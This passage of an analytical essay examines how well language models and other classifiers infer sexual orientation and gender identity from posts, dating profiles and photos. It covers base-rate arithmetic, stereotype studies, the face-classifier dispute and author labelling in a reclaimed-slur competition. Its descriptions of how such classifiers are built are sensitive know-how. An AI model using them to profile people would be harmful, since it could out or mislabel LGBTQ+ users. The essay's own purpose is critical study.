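If 93% of users were straight, the baseline Brier score would be about 0.13. A baseline of 0.29 implies that the largest class was about 82–84%. In the full dataset, 51,606 users were straight, 5,573 gay and 2,767 bisexual, so 86% were straight and the baseline would be 0.25. A random sample of 300 could easily be 84% straight but would very rarely be 93% straight. The ethnicity figures have a smaller mismatch of the same kind, so perhaps the accuracies and the Brier scores came from different samples. The conclusion holds either way, because 67% is well below both 82% and 93%.

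The totals also limit precision, the share of "gay" or "bisexual" labels that are correct. GPT-3.5 mislabelled 33 of every 100 authors. If 16 of every 100 were gay or bisexual, precision would be highest if GPT-3.5 labelled all 16 correctly and its 33 errors were all straight people labelled gay or bisexual. In that case, 16 of its 49 "gay" or "bisexual" labels would be correct, about a third. If it missed any of the 16, precision would be lower.

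A model that assigns minority orientations too readily would make errors like these, and some later models do this when they invent people. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four LLMs generate descriptions of individuals. Under one type of prompt, GPT-4o mini described 93% of 500 men and 89% of 500 women as LGBTQ. Inventing a person is a different task from reading a real person's essay, so this tendency is only a possible explanation for the OkCupid result.

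Calibration is meant to correct this kind of error. A model is calibrated if outcomes it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The researchers used isotonic regression, which compares a model's probabilities with how often its predictions were right and fits a correction that never reverses the order of the probabilities. If only 30% of the authors given a 90% probability of being gay are gay, the correction changes 90% to 30%. It can't improve the model's ability to identify which of two authors is more likely to be gay.

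After calibration, the Brier score for orientation fell from 0.42 to 0.18, better than the baseline's 0.29, while accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. These results are hard to reconcile, because a perfectly calibrated forecast can't have a Brier score below its error rate, and here the score is 0.18 and the error rate is 30%. If the lower Brier score is right, GPT-3.5's original probabilities contained some information about orientation but were badly scaled. The improvement is a reason to run a better test, but it is too uncertain to rely on much.

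GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its 67% is a historical result. Repeating the test on a current model would be awkward. In the 2021 revision of the dataset, *OkCupid Profile Data for Introductory Statistics and Data Science Courses*, Kim and Escobedo-Land added random noise to the ages and shuffled the essays so that they no longer match the profiles. The shuffling protects the users but removes the link between essay and orientation that the test relied on. In June of the same year, the journal that had published the dataset printed Xiao and Ma's *A Letter to the Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education* (2021), which called for a review of the dataset.

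### What newer tests measure

There seems to be no equivalent test of a model from 2025 or 2026 for either orientation or transgender identity. The closest is by Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Anthropic's Claude play each person in a chat about their mental health. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 try to infer 21 characteristics from each transcript. It offered a guess about orientation in 43 of the 240 chats, and its first guess was right in 40 of those 43 (93.0%).

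That is much better than 67%, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The orientations belonged to real survey respondents, but Claude wrote the chats, so GPT-5.4 may partly be recognising another model's stereotypes, as with SynthPAI. Most people in a national survey are straight, so a program that always answered "straight" might also have got about 40 of the 43 right. The most complete profile that GPT-5.4 reconstructed was of a married woman whom it labelled straight, which is an easy inference. GPT-5.4 also found evidence of orientation in 32% of a set of real counselling transcripts, compared with 18% of the synthetic chats, so real conversations may reveal orientation more often. The 21 characteristics include sex but not gender identity.

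Other recent benchmarks leave out both attributes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, tested six models on 12 characteristics of more than 500 invented users, including their health and religion. They argue that inventing users is ethically necessary because researchers can hardly ask people for informed consent to a study of how far a model can violate their privacy. *Beyond PII* (2025) also notes the lack of real-world datasets for this research. Consent may be easier to obtain than Li and colleagues suggest. The Facebook likes study used volunteers, and Alizadeh and colleagues used people who had given their handles in a survey. Researchers could survey adults about their orientation and gender identity, explain the experiment, and ask permission to run a model on their posts.

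Some papers have similar task names or outputs but don't measure how accurately LLMs infer real users' identities. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) includes a "gender identity inference" task, in which a model reads a made-up sentence and chooses male, female or nonbinary. The correct answer depends only on the pronoun, so "xe" counts as nonbinary even if the name in the sentence is Alex. The task tests whether a model relies on the pronoun over the name, and it has no transgender category. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) had an LLM decide whether real Twitter users were LGBT and used its answers as labels, but had no statements from the users themselves to check them against.

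### From error rates to false positives

Even without a measured error rate, one can calculate what a given error rate would mean. The calculation requires recall, the base rate and specificity, which is the share of people without the characteristic whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. If specificity is 90%, the system wrongly flags 10% of people without the characteristic.

Write N for the number of accounts, b for the base rate, r for recall and s for specificity. There are N × b people with the characteristic, and the system flags a share r of them. There are N × (1 − b) people without it, and the system flags a share 1 − s of them. So

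correct flags = N × b × r

false flags = N × (1 − b) × (1 − s)

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − s))

Suppose someone runs a system with 90% recall and 90% specificity on a million accounts, 70,000 (7%) of which belong to LGBTQ+ people. The system flags 63,000 of those accounts and misses 7,000. It also flags 10% of the other 930,000, or 93,000. Precision is therefore 40% (63,000 of 156,000 flagged accounts), so most of the people flagged aren't LGBTQ+, even though the system classifies 90% of all accounts correctly.

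The 90% figures are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that an LLM reaches them for orientation. The base rates are better known. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.*, based on interviews with over 13,000 adults in 2025, reports that 9% of Americans identify as LGBTQ+, up from about 7% in 2021–2023. The share is 23% among adults under 30 and 2.3% among those 65 and over. Between 1% and 2% of adults identify as transgender. The table applies the same hypothetical system to a million people at each rate.

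| Group | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| LGBTQ+, adults under 30 | 23% | 207,000 | 77,000 | 73% |
| LGBTQ+, all adults in 2025 | 9% | 81,000 | 91,000 | 47% |
| LGBTQ+, all adults in 2021–2023 | 7% | 63,000 | 93,000 | 40% |
| LGBTQ+, adults aged 65 and over | 2.3% | 20,700 | 97,700 | 17% |
| Transgender, lower end of Gallup's range | 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |

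The likelihood ratios from the previous section give the same result. The system flags 90% of people with the characteristic and 10% of people without it, so a flag is a single cue with a ratio of 9. Multiplying the starting odds of 7 to 93 by 9 gives 63 to 93.

The table assumes that recall and specificity are the same in every group, but in practice they will differ, since 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds write about themselves differently. The users of any one platform also differ from the adults Gallup surveyed, 5% of whom gave no answer. Even so, whoever uses such a system has to know roughly how common the characteristic is among the accounts it searches, because a flag on a 70-year-old's account is much weaker evidence than the same flag on a 20-year-old's.

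Accuracy is a misleading measure when the base rate is low, because a program that flags nobody can still score well. At a base rate of 7%, such a program is 93% accurate, which beats the hypothetical system's 90%, and at 1% it is 99% accurate. A similar problem appears in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), where Claude guessed people's race from their posts. It was right for 79% of the posts for which it gave an answer, but 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have done as well. Claude recognised 96% of the White authors and did little better than chance on every other group. A reported accuracy for orientation therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of labelling everyone straight.

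### Why test scores can be too high

Balanced test sets are the simplest cause of inflated scores. A 2017 study of faces used 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people from a dating site. Half of the sample was gay and half was straight, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the program picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Like the AUC in the likes study, this figure only measures how well a program tells apart the two people in a pair. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) warn of "illusory precision" in studies of this kind. They argue that people always guess someone's orientation in a social context, so measuring it without that context can mislead.

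A test set can have this effect without being evenly split between positives and negatives. Heslin and colleagues tested their health records tool on a set of passages of which about 15% were positive. The tool's scores imply about 15 false flags among 1,695 negative passages, or a specificity of roughly 99.1%. If only 1% of the passages had been positive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 51% instead of 95%.

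The people in a test set also tend to be unusually open about their orientation, because researchers can only score a guess about someone who has stated the answer. OkCupid users did so in a public profile, next to a photograph, in and around a city with a large gay community. Recall measured on people like them is a poor guide to recall for men who hide their orientation, who probably have more to lose from a correct guess. Some of these men may be in the test set as "straight" because they ticked that box. If the model labels one of them gay, the test counts a correct guess as a false positive. Measured recall is therefore too high for people who aren't out, and measured specificity may be slightly too low.

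Dating profiles are also unusual because people write them to tell strangers who they are and whom they want to meet, which a typical week of social media posts doesn't do. The OkCupid researchers checked how much this mattered for gender by also testing GPT-3.5 on student essays about set topics. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 90% on the dating profiles before they removed the ones with gendered words. They ran no such check for orientation, where the drop could well be larger because people have an obvious reason to mention the gender of the partner they want in a dating profile.

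Tests with only two labels make the task easier by excluding people who fit neither. A test limited to "gay" and "straight" leaves out bisexual people, who make up more than half of LGBTQ+ adults in Gallup's survey and 56% of the women in the OkCupid data who weren't straight. They are probably among the hardest people to classify. If a bisexual woman writes about her husband, for example, the obvious but wrong guess is that she is straight. A system in real use will still have to classify people like her. The OkCupid test was better than most in this respect because it included bisexual users. But the site offered only two options for sex, neither accurate for nonbinary people, and didn't record whether users were trans, so the 86% figure for gender doesn't properly cover either group.

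Finally, a score may cover only the cases in which a model agreed to answer. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) asked models to guess gender or race from names, using 200 names per task and several wordings of the request. With the standard wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered for only 8% of the names in the Chinese gender task and was right on 94% of those. When asked for the majority gender instead, it answered for every name and was right on 55%. Every wording that produced more answers also lowered their accuracy. Examples in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) show that models also refuse questions about orientation, at least for photographs. GPT-5.4's 93.0% in the mental health chats likewise covers only the 18% of cases in which it offered a guess. Its accuracy could be quite different if it were pressed to label all 240 people.

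### How good would a better model have to be?

One might reply that these are teething problems. Models have improved enormously since GPT-3.5, and a system with far fewer errors would have far fewer false positives. That is true as arithmetic, and the formula also gives the specificity it would take:

1 − s = b × r × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − b))

If the base rate is 1%, roughly the share of adults who are trans, and recall is 90%, specificity has to be 99.1% for half the flags to be correct. For 90% to be correct, it has to be 99.9%, meaning the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand people who aren't trans. For 99% to be correct, it has to be 99.99%.

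The evidence in people's posts also has to be strong enough. A specificity of 99.9% with 90% recall corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 900. If each cue were 1.5 times more common among trans people, reaching that ratio would take 17 independent cues, all pointing the same way. Explicit disclosures can easily be that strong, and better models will find more of them and misread fewer, but no model can find evidence that the posts don't contain. In the OkCupid test, the researchers briefly tried a GPT-4 model from April 2024 and found no clear difference in accuracy from GPT-3.5. This surprised them because Staab and colleagues had found that bigger models did better. One brief comparison of two old models can't show whether accuracy was limited by the models or by the essays.

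Even if a system did reach 99.9%, proving it would take a large test. If it wrongly flagged none of 1,000 cis users, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 1%, that would mean a precision of 75% instead of 90%. The survey answers would also have to be almost free of error, because a few trans people who hadn't said they were trans would distort the result.

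A system that flags only the clearest cases can have high precision despite a low base rate. Suppose it finds just 20% of LGBTQ+ users but has a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million accounts at a base rate of 7%, it would flag 14,000 people correctly and 930 wrongly, for a precision of 94%. The Twitter health studies worked roughly this way, since they looked for phrases in which people described themselves. The base-rate problem is therefore much more serious for guesses from weak cues than for reading self-disclosures. Someone who insists on an answer for every account gets the weak guesses too, and can't tell them apart from the strong ones unless the system reports well-calibrated probabilities.

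Better accuracy also doesn't reduce every kind of harm. If the hypothetical system's recall rose to 99% and its specificity to 99.9%, again with a million accounts and a base rate of 7%, false flags would fall from 93,000 to 930, so far fewer straight, cis people would be mislabelled. But correct flags would rise from 63,000 to 69,300, outing 6,300 more people if they hadn't chosen to be known as LGBTQ+. The label would also be harder to deny. A man whose employer confronts him with a flag can plausibly say that the program made a mistake when 60% of flags are wrong, but he probably won't be believed when 99% are right.

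## Stereotypes as evidence

A stereotype is a belief that members of a group tend to share some trait, which people apply to individuals they know little about. "Lesbians don't wear make-up" is one, and people also use it in reverse, to conclude that a woman without make-up is a lesbian. A statistical regularity is a measured difference in how common a trait is in two groups, for a particular population at a particular time. Unlike either, a self-disclosure concerns one person, and a reader can understand it without any beliefs about the rest of the group.

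Some stereotypes exaggerate a real difference between groups. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, describes an online survey of 8,000 Americans about their appearance, habits and orientation. Of the 253 lesbians in it, 5 (2%) were over six feet tall, compared with 16 of the 3,333 heterosexual women (0.5%), so being that tall was about four times as common among the lesbians. But anyone who treated it as a sign of being a lesbian would be wrong about 16 of the 21 women they picked out from these two groups, and would miss 98% of the lesbians.

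### Why a guess from indirect cues needs a generalisation

One can argue in four steps that a guess from indirect cues always relies on beliefs about groups:

1. An indirect cue doesn't state the person's identity.
2. The cue is evidence of the identity only if it is more common among people who have that identity than among people who don't.
3. How common the cue is in each group is a fact about groups, which one person's posts can't establish.
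4. So anyone who guesses from the cue is relying on a generalisation about groups.

The first step is true by definition, and the second follows from the formula for combining cues. The third holds even when a model has 800 of someone's comments and so seems to be looking at the individual, because more comments only supply more cues, and each cue still needs its own generalisation. Some of these generalisations are harmless. If a man mentions his boyfriend, a reader has to assume that men with boyfriends are attracted to men, which is so close to the meaning of "boyfriend" that nobody would call it a stereotype.

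The argument shows that guesses use generalisations, but whether these are stereotypes depends on where they came from. The Facebook likes model learned its generalisations from users whose profiles gave their orientation. An LLM learns from text, which includes what gay people write about their lives but also jokes, fiction and hostile commentary about them. It could easily learn how people portray gay men as well as how gay men write, and its answer won't show which of the two it used.

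A defender of such guesses can reply that above-chance results vindicate the generalisations. There is something to this, since a program whose beliefs were all unrelated to the truth would do no better than chance. But a rule can beat chance and still fail for a large share of people. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a very simple one on pairs of women, one lesbian and one straight. If only one of them wore eyeshadow, the rule guessed that she was the straight one, and otherwise it tossed a coin. It was right 63% of the time. For this rule,

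accuracy = 50% + (share of straight women who wear eyeshadow − share of lesbians who do) / 2

so 63% implies a gap of about 26 percentage points. The shares might be 60% and 34%, for example. In that case 40% of straight women would go without eyeshadow and a third of lesbians would wear it, so the rule would have "worked" while the stereotype was false of a great many women.

An above-chance score also doesn't identify the cue that produced it. Researchers have argued about this for years in the case of photographs.

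### The dispute over faces

The study of dating-site photographs in the previous section is Wang and Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018). They used an existing network, trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, to turn each face into a list of numbers, and then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. The classifier's 81% score for pairs of men used one picture of each person, and its score for pairs of women was 71%. With five pictures, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

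Wang and Kosinski found that the gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than the straight men's, and the lesbians' slightly more masculine than the straight women's. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the stereotype that gay men look feminine was a poor guide by itself. Models based only on how feminine or masculine a face was identified gay men with 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%.

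Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that grooming and presentation could explain much of the result. In their survey, lesbians wore eyeshadow much less than straight women did, and gay men and lesbians both wore glasses more often. Adding six more yes/no questions, on topics such as hair length and working outdoors, to the eyeshadow rule raised its accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71% for women. They also questioned the hormonal explanation for gay men's fainter beards. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men, but one group of men in their forties showed no such difference. Fashion explains this pattern more easily than hormones do. They suggested that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in jaws and foreheads, since a picture taken from below enlarges the chin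 and shrinks the forehead.

The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to match the network's score for women. It doesn't show that the network used that information, and the people surveyed weren't the people in the photographs.

In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differed. For example, the lesbians in their pictures used less eye make-up, and straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. But they point out that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women, and that the classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on the dating site's. They also argue that the threat to privacy would remain even if grooming explained everything, because people make many of these choices without thinking. They insist that the study isn't about the origins of sexual orientation, which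 is hard to reconcile with their argument that the fit with hormone theory supports the classifier's validity.

Later studies partly supported both sides. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, collected 20,910 new dating photographs and trained a similar classifier, which reached 68% for men and 77% for women. Camera angle was unrelated to orientation, which counts against that part of the critics' explanation. Changes of make-up, glasses and facial hair didn't alter the classifier's predictions either, although this test used only portraits that the critics had taken of themselves. However, a classifier trained on pictures so blurred that little more than the main colours remained still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. Women were also easier to classify than men in Leuner's data, the reverse of the original result. This reversal would be unlikely if both classifiers were mainly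 detecting the same fixed difference in facial structure, though Leuner's sample was also more varied in race and country.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered up the faces until only a thin border of background was left, and could still classify people's sexual orientation better than chance. Three numbers giving the brightness of each colour channel were also enough to beat chance. The background shows no facial features, so presentation, or something else about how people take pictures, must account for at least part of the signal, though not necessarily all of it.

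The original accuracy figures are in some doubt. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Andrew Gelman passes on an anonymous reanalysis in which the score fell below 0.57 after the analysts reshuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski posted online. Gelman hadn't checked the reanalysis. The posted data also contained noise added to protect participants, although the accompanying notes led users to expect only minimal differences. Leuner's result doesn't depend on those data, so it is safer evidence that dating photographs carry some information about orientation.

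Whether such a program relies on a man's jaw or his glasses makes little difference to him if it outs him, but it matters a lot for how far the result generalises, because fashions change and people who are out may deliberately signal their orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook pictures the men had posted themselves, but with only 52% accuracy from pictures their friends had posted. Social media posts are also self-presentation, so a model that learns how openly gay people present themselves in posts may be of little use for recognising anyone else.

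### Assuming everyone is straight, and flagging whoever fits a type

An LLM's generalisations can lead to two opposite errors. It may classify everyone as straight and cisgender unless they say otherwise, or it may flag anyone who fits a stereotype of LGBTQ+ people.

*On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested the first error with dialogue from film scripts. The study replaced the characters' names in 271 conversations between a man and a woman that contained no explicit clues to the speakers' genders. Three small models from 2023, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, then classified each relationship as one of 13 types, of which lovers, spouses and courting couples counted as romantic. Since the rest of the dialogue stayed the same, only the names could change the answer. The models identified fewer of the romantic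 relationships when both names belonged to the same gender, and in the smaller Llama model recall was lowest for two men. That model's precision hardly changed, at 78–84%, so its romantic labels were about equally reliable whatever the genders of the names.

The gap was smaller for Asian names. The researchers found that the model's internal representations of those names contained almost no information about gender, which supports the view that gender caused the difference. Part of the gap between pairs of men and pairs of women may arise because the models were more likely to predict romance whenever a woman's name appeared. All the romantic dialogue was also originally between a man and a woman, so the test can't show how well models interpret the way gay couples talk. Still, a model with this bias would tend to interpret a man's posts about weekends with "Mark" as posts about a friend.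 If it infers users' genders from their first names, as the web-browsing models seem to have done, it could make this mistake with no other clue to the user's gender.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* found evidence of the opposite tendency when it asked four models from 2024 to invent people. Each prompt gave a first name or a group label such as "a Hispanic man" and requested a 200-word description followed by a list of attributes. For sexual orientation, the model had to choose heterosexual, homosexual or bisexual.

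The very high LGBTQ shares mentioned in the previous section came from prompts that gave GPT-4o mini only a first name. It made 60% of the men gay and 33% bisexual. The women it described as LGBTQ were all bisexual, so there wasn't a single lesbian among 500 women. With group labels, its answers varied enormously:

| Group label in the prompt (50 descriptions each) | Described as LGBTQ |
|---|---|
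| White | 46% |
| Hispanic | 74% |
| Black | 82% |
| Asian | 92% |
| Baby boomer | 2% |
| Generation X | 52% |
| Millennial | 100% |
| Generation Z | 98% |

The age pattern shows how a real difference between groups can turn into a stereotype. Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to identify as LGBTQ+, but Gallup's figure for adults under 30 is 23%, far below 98%. The stereotype also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave a first name typical of baby boomers instead of the label, the LGBTQ share was 82%.

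These percentages should be discounted somewhat, because two of the three options were LGBTQ and a program choosing at random would have picked one of them two thirds of the time. People also seldom mention that someone is straight, so text that states an orientation probably greatly overrepresents LGBTQ people. That may explain why models can overlook gay couples in one experiment and generate a largely bisexual population in another. They may treat people as straight by default but become more likely to give other answers when a prompt asks for an orientation. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, asking a model whether someone is gay would make a "yes" more likely.

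The two errors don't cancel out. Some people are invisible to both kinds of program, as these invented users show:

| User | Program that assumes everyone is straight and cis | Program that flags whoever fits a type |
|---|---|---|
| A gay man who posts about football and his "partner" | Misses him | Misses him |
| A bisexual woman who posts about her husband | Misses her | Misses her |
| A trans woman whose posts resemble those of other women her age | Misses that she is trans | Misses that she is trans |
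| A gay man who posts about musicals and fashion | Misses him | Flags him correctly |
| A straight man who posts about musicals and fashion | Classifies him correctly | Flags him wrongly |
| A straight woman with short hair who works outdoors and posts about both | Classifies her correctly | Flags her wrongly |

A program that classifies people by stereotype will pick out the most stereotypical members of a group and present them as representative of the whole group. If people then use its output to study what gay men are like, the results will seem to confirm the stereotype.

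### Studies that start from a known identity

In much of the research on LLM stereotypes, researchers tell a model that someone is gay or trans and examine what it writes. This is only indirect evidence about inferring identity from posts, which is the reverse task. A model that describes gay men as flamboyant won't necessarily conclude that a flamboyant writer is gay. But these studies do show which associations a model could use.

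In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) define stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is, two dimensions from social psychology. They asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2) how society views seven groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama gave higher ratings than the people did but in much the same pattern, with nonbinary people among the lowest. The words people most often gave to describe the groups included "confused" for bisexual and nonbinary people and "normal" for heterosexuals. Gemini also gave "confused" for bisexual people, and "fashionable" and "flamboyant" for gay men.

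These questions were explicitly about society's views, and a model can report a prejudice accurately without relying on it in other tasks. Ostrow and Lopez therefore also had the models write descriptions and stories, and at least some of these associations appeared even though the prompts didn't ask about public opinion. Words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", came up often for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians, and in one story villagers condemned a bisexual character as a deviant.

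In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) found a subtler narrowing of subject matter when they had four models play people with stated identities in everyday situations. When a user asked about holiday plans, Google's Gemma playing a cis man talked about a small gathering with his siblings, while Gemma playing a gay man complained about an aunt who had called his boyfriend "just a friend". Either answer is plausible on its own, but the models made identity the topic too often. Conversations with queer patients, for example, focused disproportionately on sexual health or medical transition. Letters of recommendation differed much less, so the narrowing isn't inevitable.

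The researchers then removed the identity words from some of the role-play and asked LGBTQ+ annotators to guess whether the character was queer. From the answers, they estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's were still clearly recognisable. This supports the earlier worry about synthetic benchmarks for orientation, since a high score on one might be weak evidence of how well a model classifies people like the football fan in the table above.

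A generalisation can also mislead when it is true on average. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took posts by people in distress that didn't mention identities such as being bisexual or straight, and added a sentence at the start that did, such as "I'm bisexual" or "I'm straight". They counted how often six models' replies presumed that the identity was a cause of the distress, although the post didn't suggest it. On one set of Reddit posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 4.6% of replies when the added identity was marginalised and 0.5% when it was a majority identity. On a second set of posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. The marginalised identities included being Black, disabled or an immigrant, and immigrants had the highest rates. For trans identities, the highest rate was 15%, from Qwen3.5-9B, while another model almost never made the error.

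In one pair of replies, a model referred to the user's shame about their emotions after "I'm straight", and to shame about their bisexuality after "I'm bisexual". Stigma contributes to higher average distress among LGBTQ+ people, but that doesn't show why this particular person is unhappy. The presumption will sometimes be correct, and the study measured only whether the post supported it. Detailed instructions that a clinician had helped to write reduced the overall rate to under 1%, so models can avoid most such errors when given suitable instructions. Nobody has shown that similar instructions would fix guesses about orientation, where the generalisation is often the only evidence.

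### Whether anyone can read gender identity from outside

Some critics object to any attempt to infer gender identity. Os Keyes, in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), and Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), argue that an observer can't read gender identity off a person. They were writing about automatic gender recognition, software that assigns people a gender, typically from their faces, but the reasoning also applies to text. Software has access only to outward signs, such as appearance or writing style, and these don't settle the question because two people can share them and have different identities. Ostrow and Lopez make the related complaint that most research on gender bias in language technology treats gender as binary and conflates it with physical sex.

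Predicting gender identity requires only a correlation. A program can give a 90% probability that a user is a woman without defining what makes someone a woman. Outward signs can correlate with an inner sense of identity, and a system that used them could be right about most people.

But researchers can measure the correlation only by asking people their gender and treating the answers as the truth. If Dana, the trans woman from the invented cases, says she is a woman and the program labels her "male", the program is wrong by that standard. The modest claim therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer the program's label to her answer, and anyone who enters "male" in a database as a fact about her is going beyond that claim.

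The same reasoning applies to sexual orientation when the label means identity. It applies less well to attraction and behaviour, since a man who calls himself straight may be mistaken or less than candid about whom he is attracted to. Even so, anyone checking the guess would still have to rely on what he says and does as evidence.

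## Labelling users as LGBTQ+ to recognise reclaimed slurs

Some researchers label users as LGBTQ+ to protect them from moderation software. Social media platforms use automatic classifiers to find hate speech, and these often flag a slur no matter who wrote it. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a neutral or positive way, as activists did with "queer" in the late 20th century. If a gay man jokingly greets his friends with an anti-gay slur, the platform may delete his post, even though the software is meant to protect people like him.

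Visconti and Manzi, in *SaFe Tweets @ MultiPRIDE*, describe earlier research in which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated drag queens' tweets as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Such errors may have causes other than prejudice in the model. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of more than 500 queer slang terms, found that several language models showed no bias against queer people but still couldn't process their slang.

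Perspective API is now being retired, and platforms are turning to LLMs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on 300 posts containing an anti-gay, a racist or a sexist slur. The systems agreed poorly with the majority of community annotators, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 (0 is chance agreement). WildGuard, which was built mainly to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current ones may do better.

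### How much the speaker matters

The case for labelling authors rests on the idea that the same words can be harmless from one person and hateful from another. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), using 109 templates made from tweets by people with nonbinary pronouns in their bios. They inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into each template and had trans and nonbinary annotators judge each resulting post twice. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when they imagined an author from the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they imagined an author from outside it.

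Part of this gap comes from the definition of "harmful" that the annotators were given. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively, counted only if the author was an outsider. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators a more neutral question, whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech. For the anti-gay and racist slurs, the annotators still tended to say yes less often when they imagined an author from the targeted group. So the author's identity seems to matter, though probably less than the first pair of figures suggests.

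But a model may not make good use of the information. Dorn and colleagues told GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, always correctly, that a post's author belonged to the targeted group. The best F1 score for finding harmful posts by such authors rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.53, but even then at most 40% of the posts that a model flagged were harmful.

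Chance and Chang also found mixed results when they gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume that the author was a community member. Scores rose for some models, including GPT-4o, and fell for others, including Llama 3.

### The MultiPRIDE competition

MultiPRIDE was a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same test data. It ran in 2026 as part of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Systems had to decide whether the LGBTQ+ term in each social media post was used in a reclaimed way. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues describe the data, 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. The organisers searched existing collections for words connected with homosexuality, many of them slurs, and then kept posts that also contained words such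 as "pride" or "rainbow".

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed uses | Annotator agreement | Author bios supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 (19%) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 (15%) | 0.30 | Yes |
| English | 1,711 | 147 (9%) | 0.16 | No |

Five native speakers judged each post and the majority decided the label, but nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they had meant. The organisers tried to balance the groups of annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ+. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, so the English annotators agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Visconti and Manzi give the example of two English tweets in which the writer complains about someone else using the same slur. The majority labelled one as reclaimed and the other as not reclaimed.

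The "not reclaimed" label also includes posts that aren't hateful. In the Italian test set, the word "trans" appeared in 451 posts labelled not reclaimed and only 5 labelled reclaimed, and many of the 451 were presumably ordinary uses of a neutral word. One respelling of a common Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed uses. A system could therefore classify many Italian posts correctly from the word alone, without information about the author. This helps explain why the best systems scored about 0.90 in Italian but only 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English (all scores in the competition are macro F1).

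Nineteen teams took part. Everyone could enter a version of the task that used only the posts, and a second version, for Italian and Spanish, also included users' bios. The idea of inferring identities was in the competition from the start. In *Instruction for Participants*, Draetta, Ferrando and colleagues suggested looking at what could be inferred from a profile, "such as their being part of the LGBTQ+ community or the political orientation".

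### How AIWizards labelled the authors

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, by Luca Tedeschini and Matteo Fasulo, took up this suggestion directly. Their system has three stages.

DeepSeek-V3.2 first labelled each tweet's author as LGBTQ+ (1) or not (0), based on the tweet and the author's bio, with no option for "can't tell". It assigned a 1 to 430 of the 1,086 Italian training examples (40%) and 362 of the 876 Spanish ones (41%).

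Second, the team trained a much smaller BERT-type model, which they call the user encoder, to reproduce DeepSeek's answers from the same text. The encoder is meant to turn a tweet and bio into a list of numbers that contains information about the author's apparent connection to the community.

Third, the team combined the user encoder with another model of the same type, the text encoder, which they had trained to recognise reclaimed slurs. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, and a learned gate decides how to mix the two lists:

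combined = g × text + (1 − g) × user

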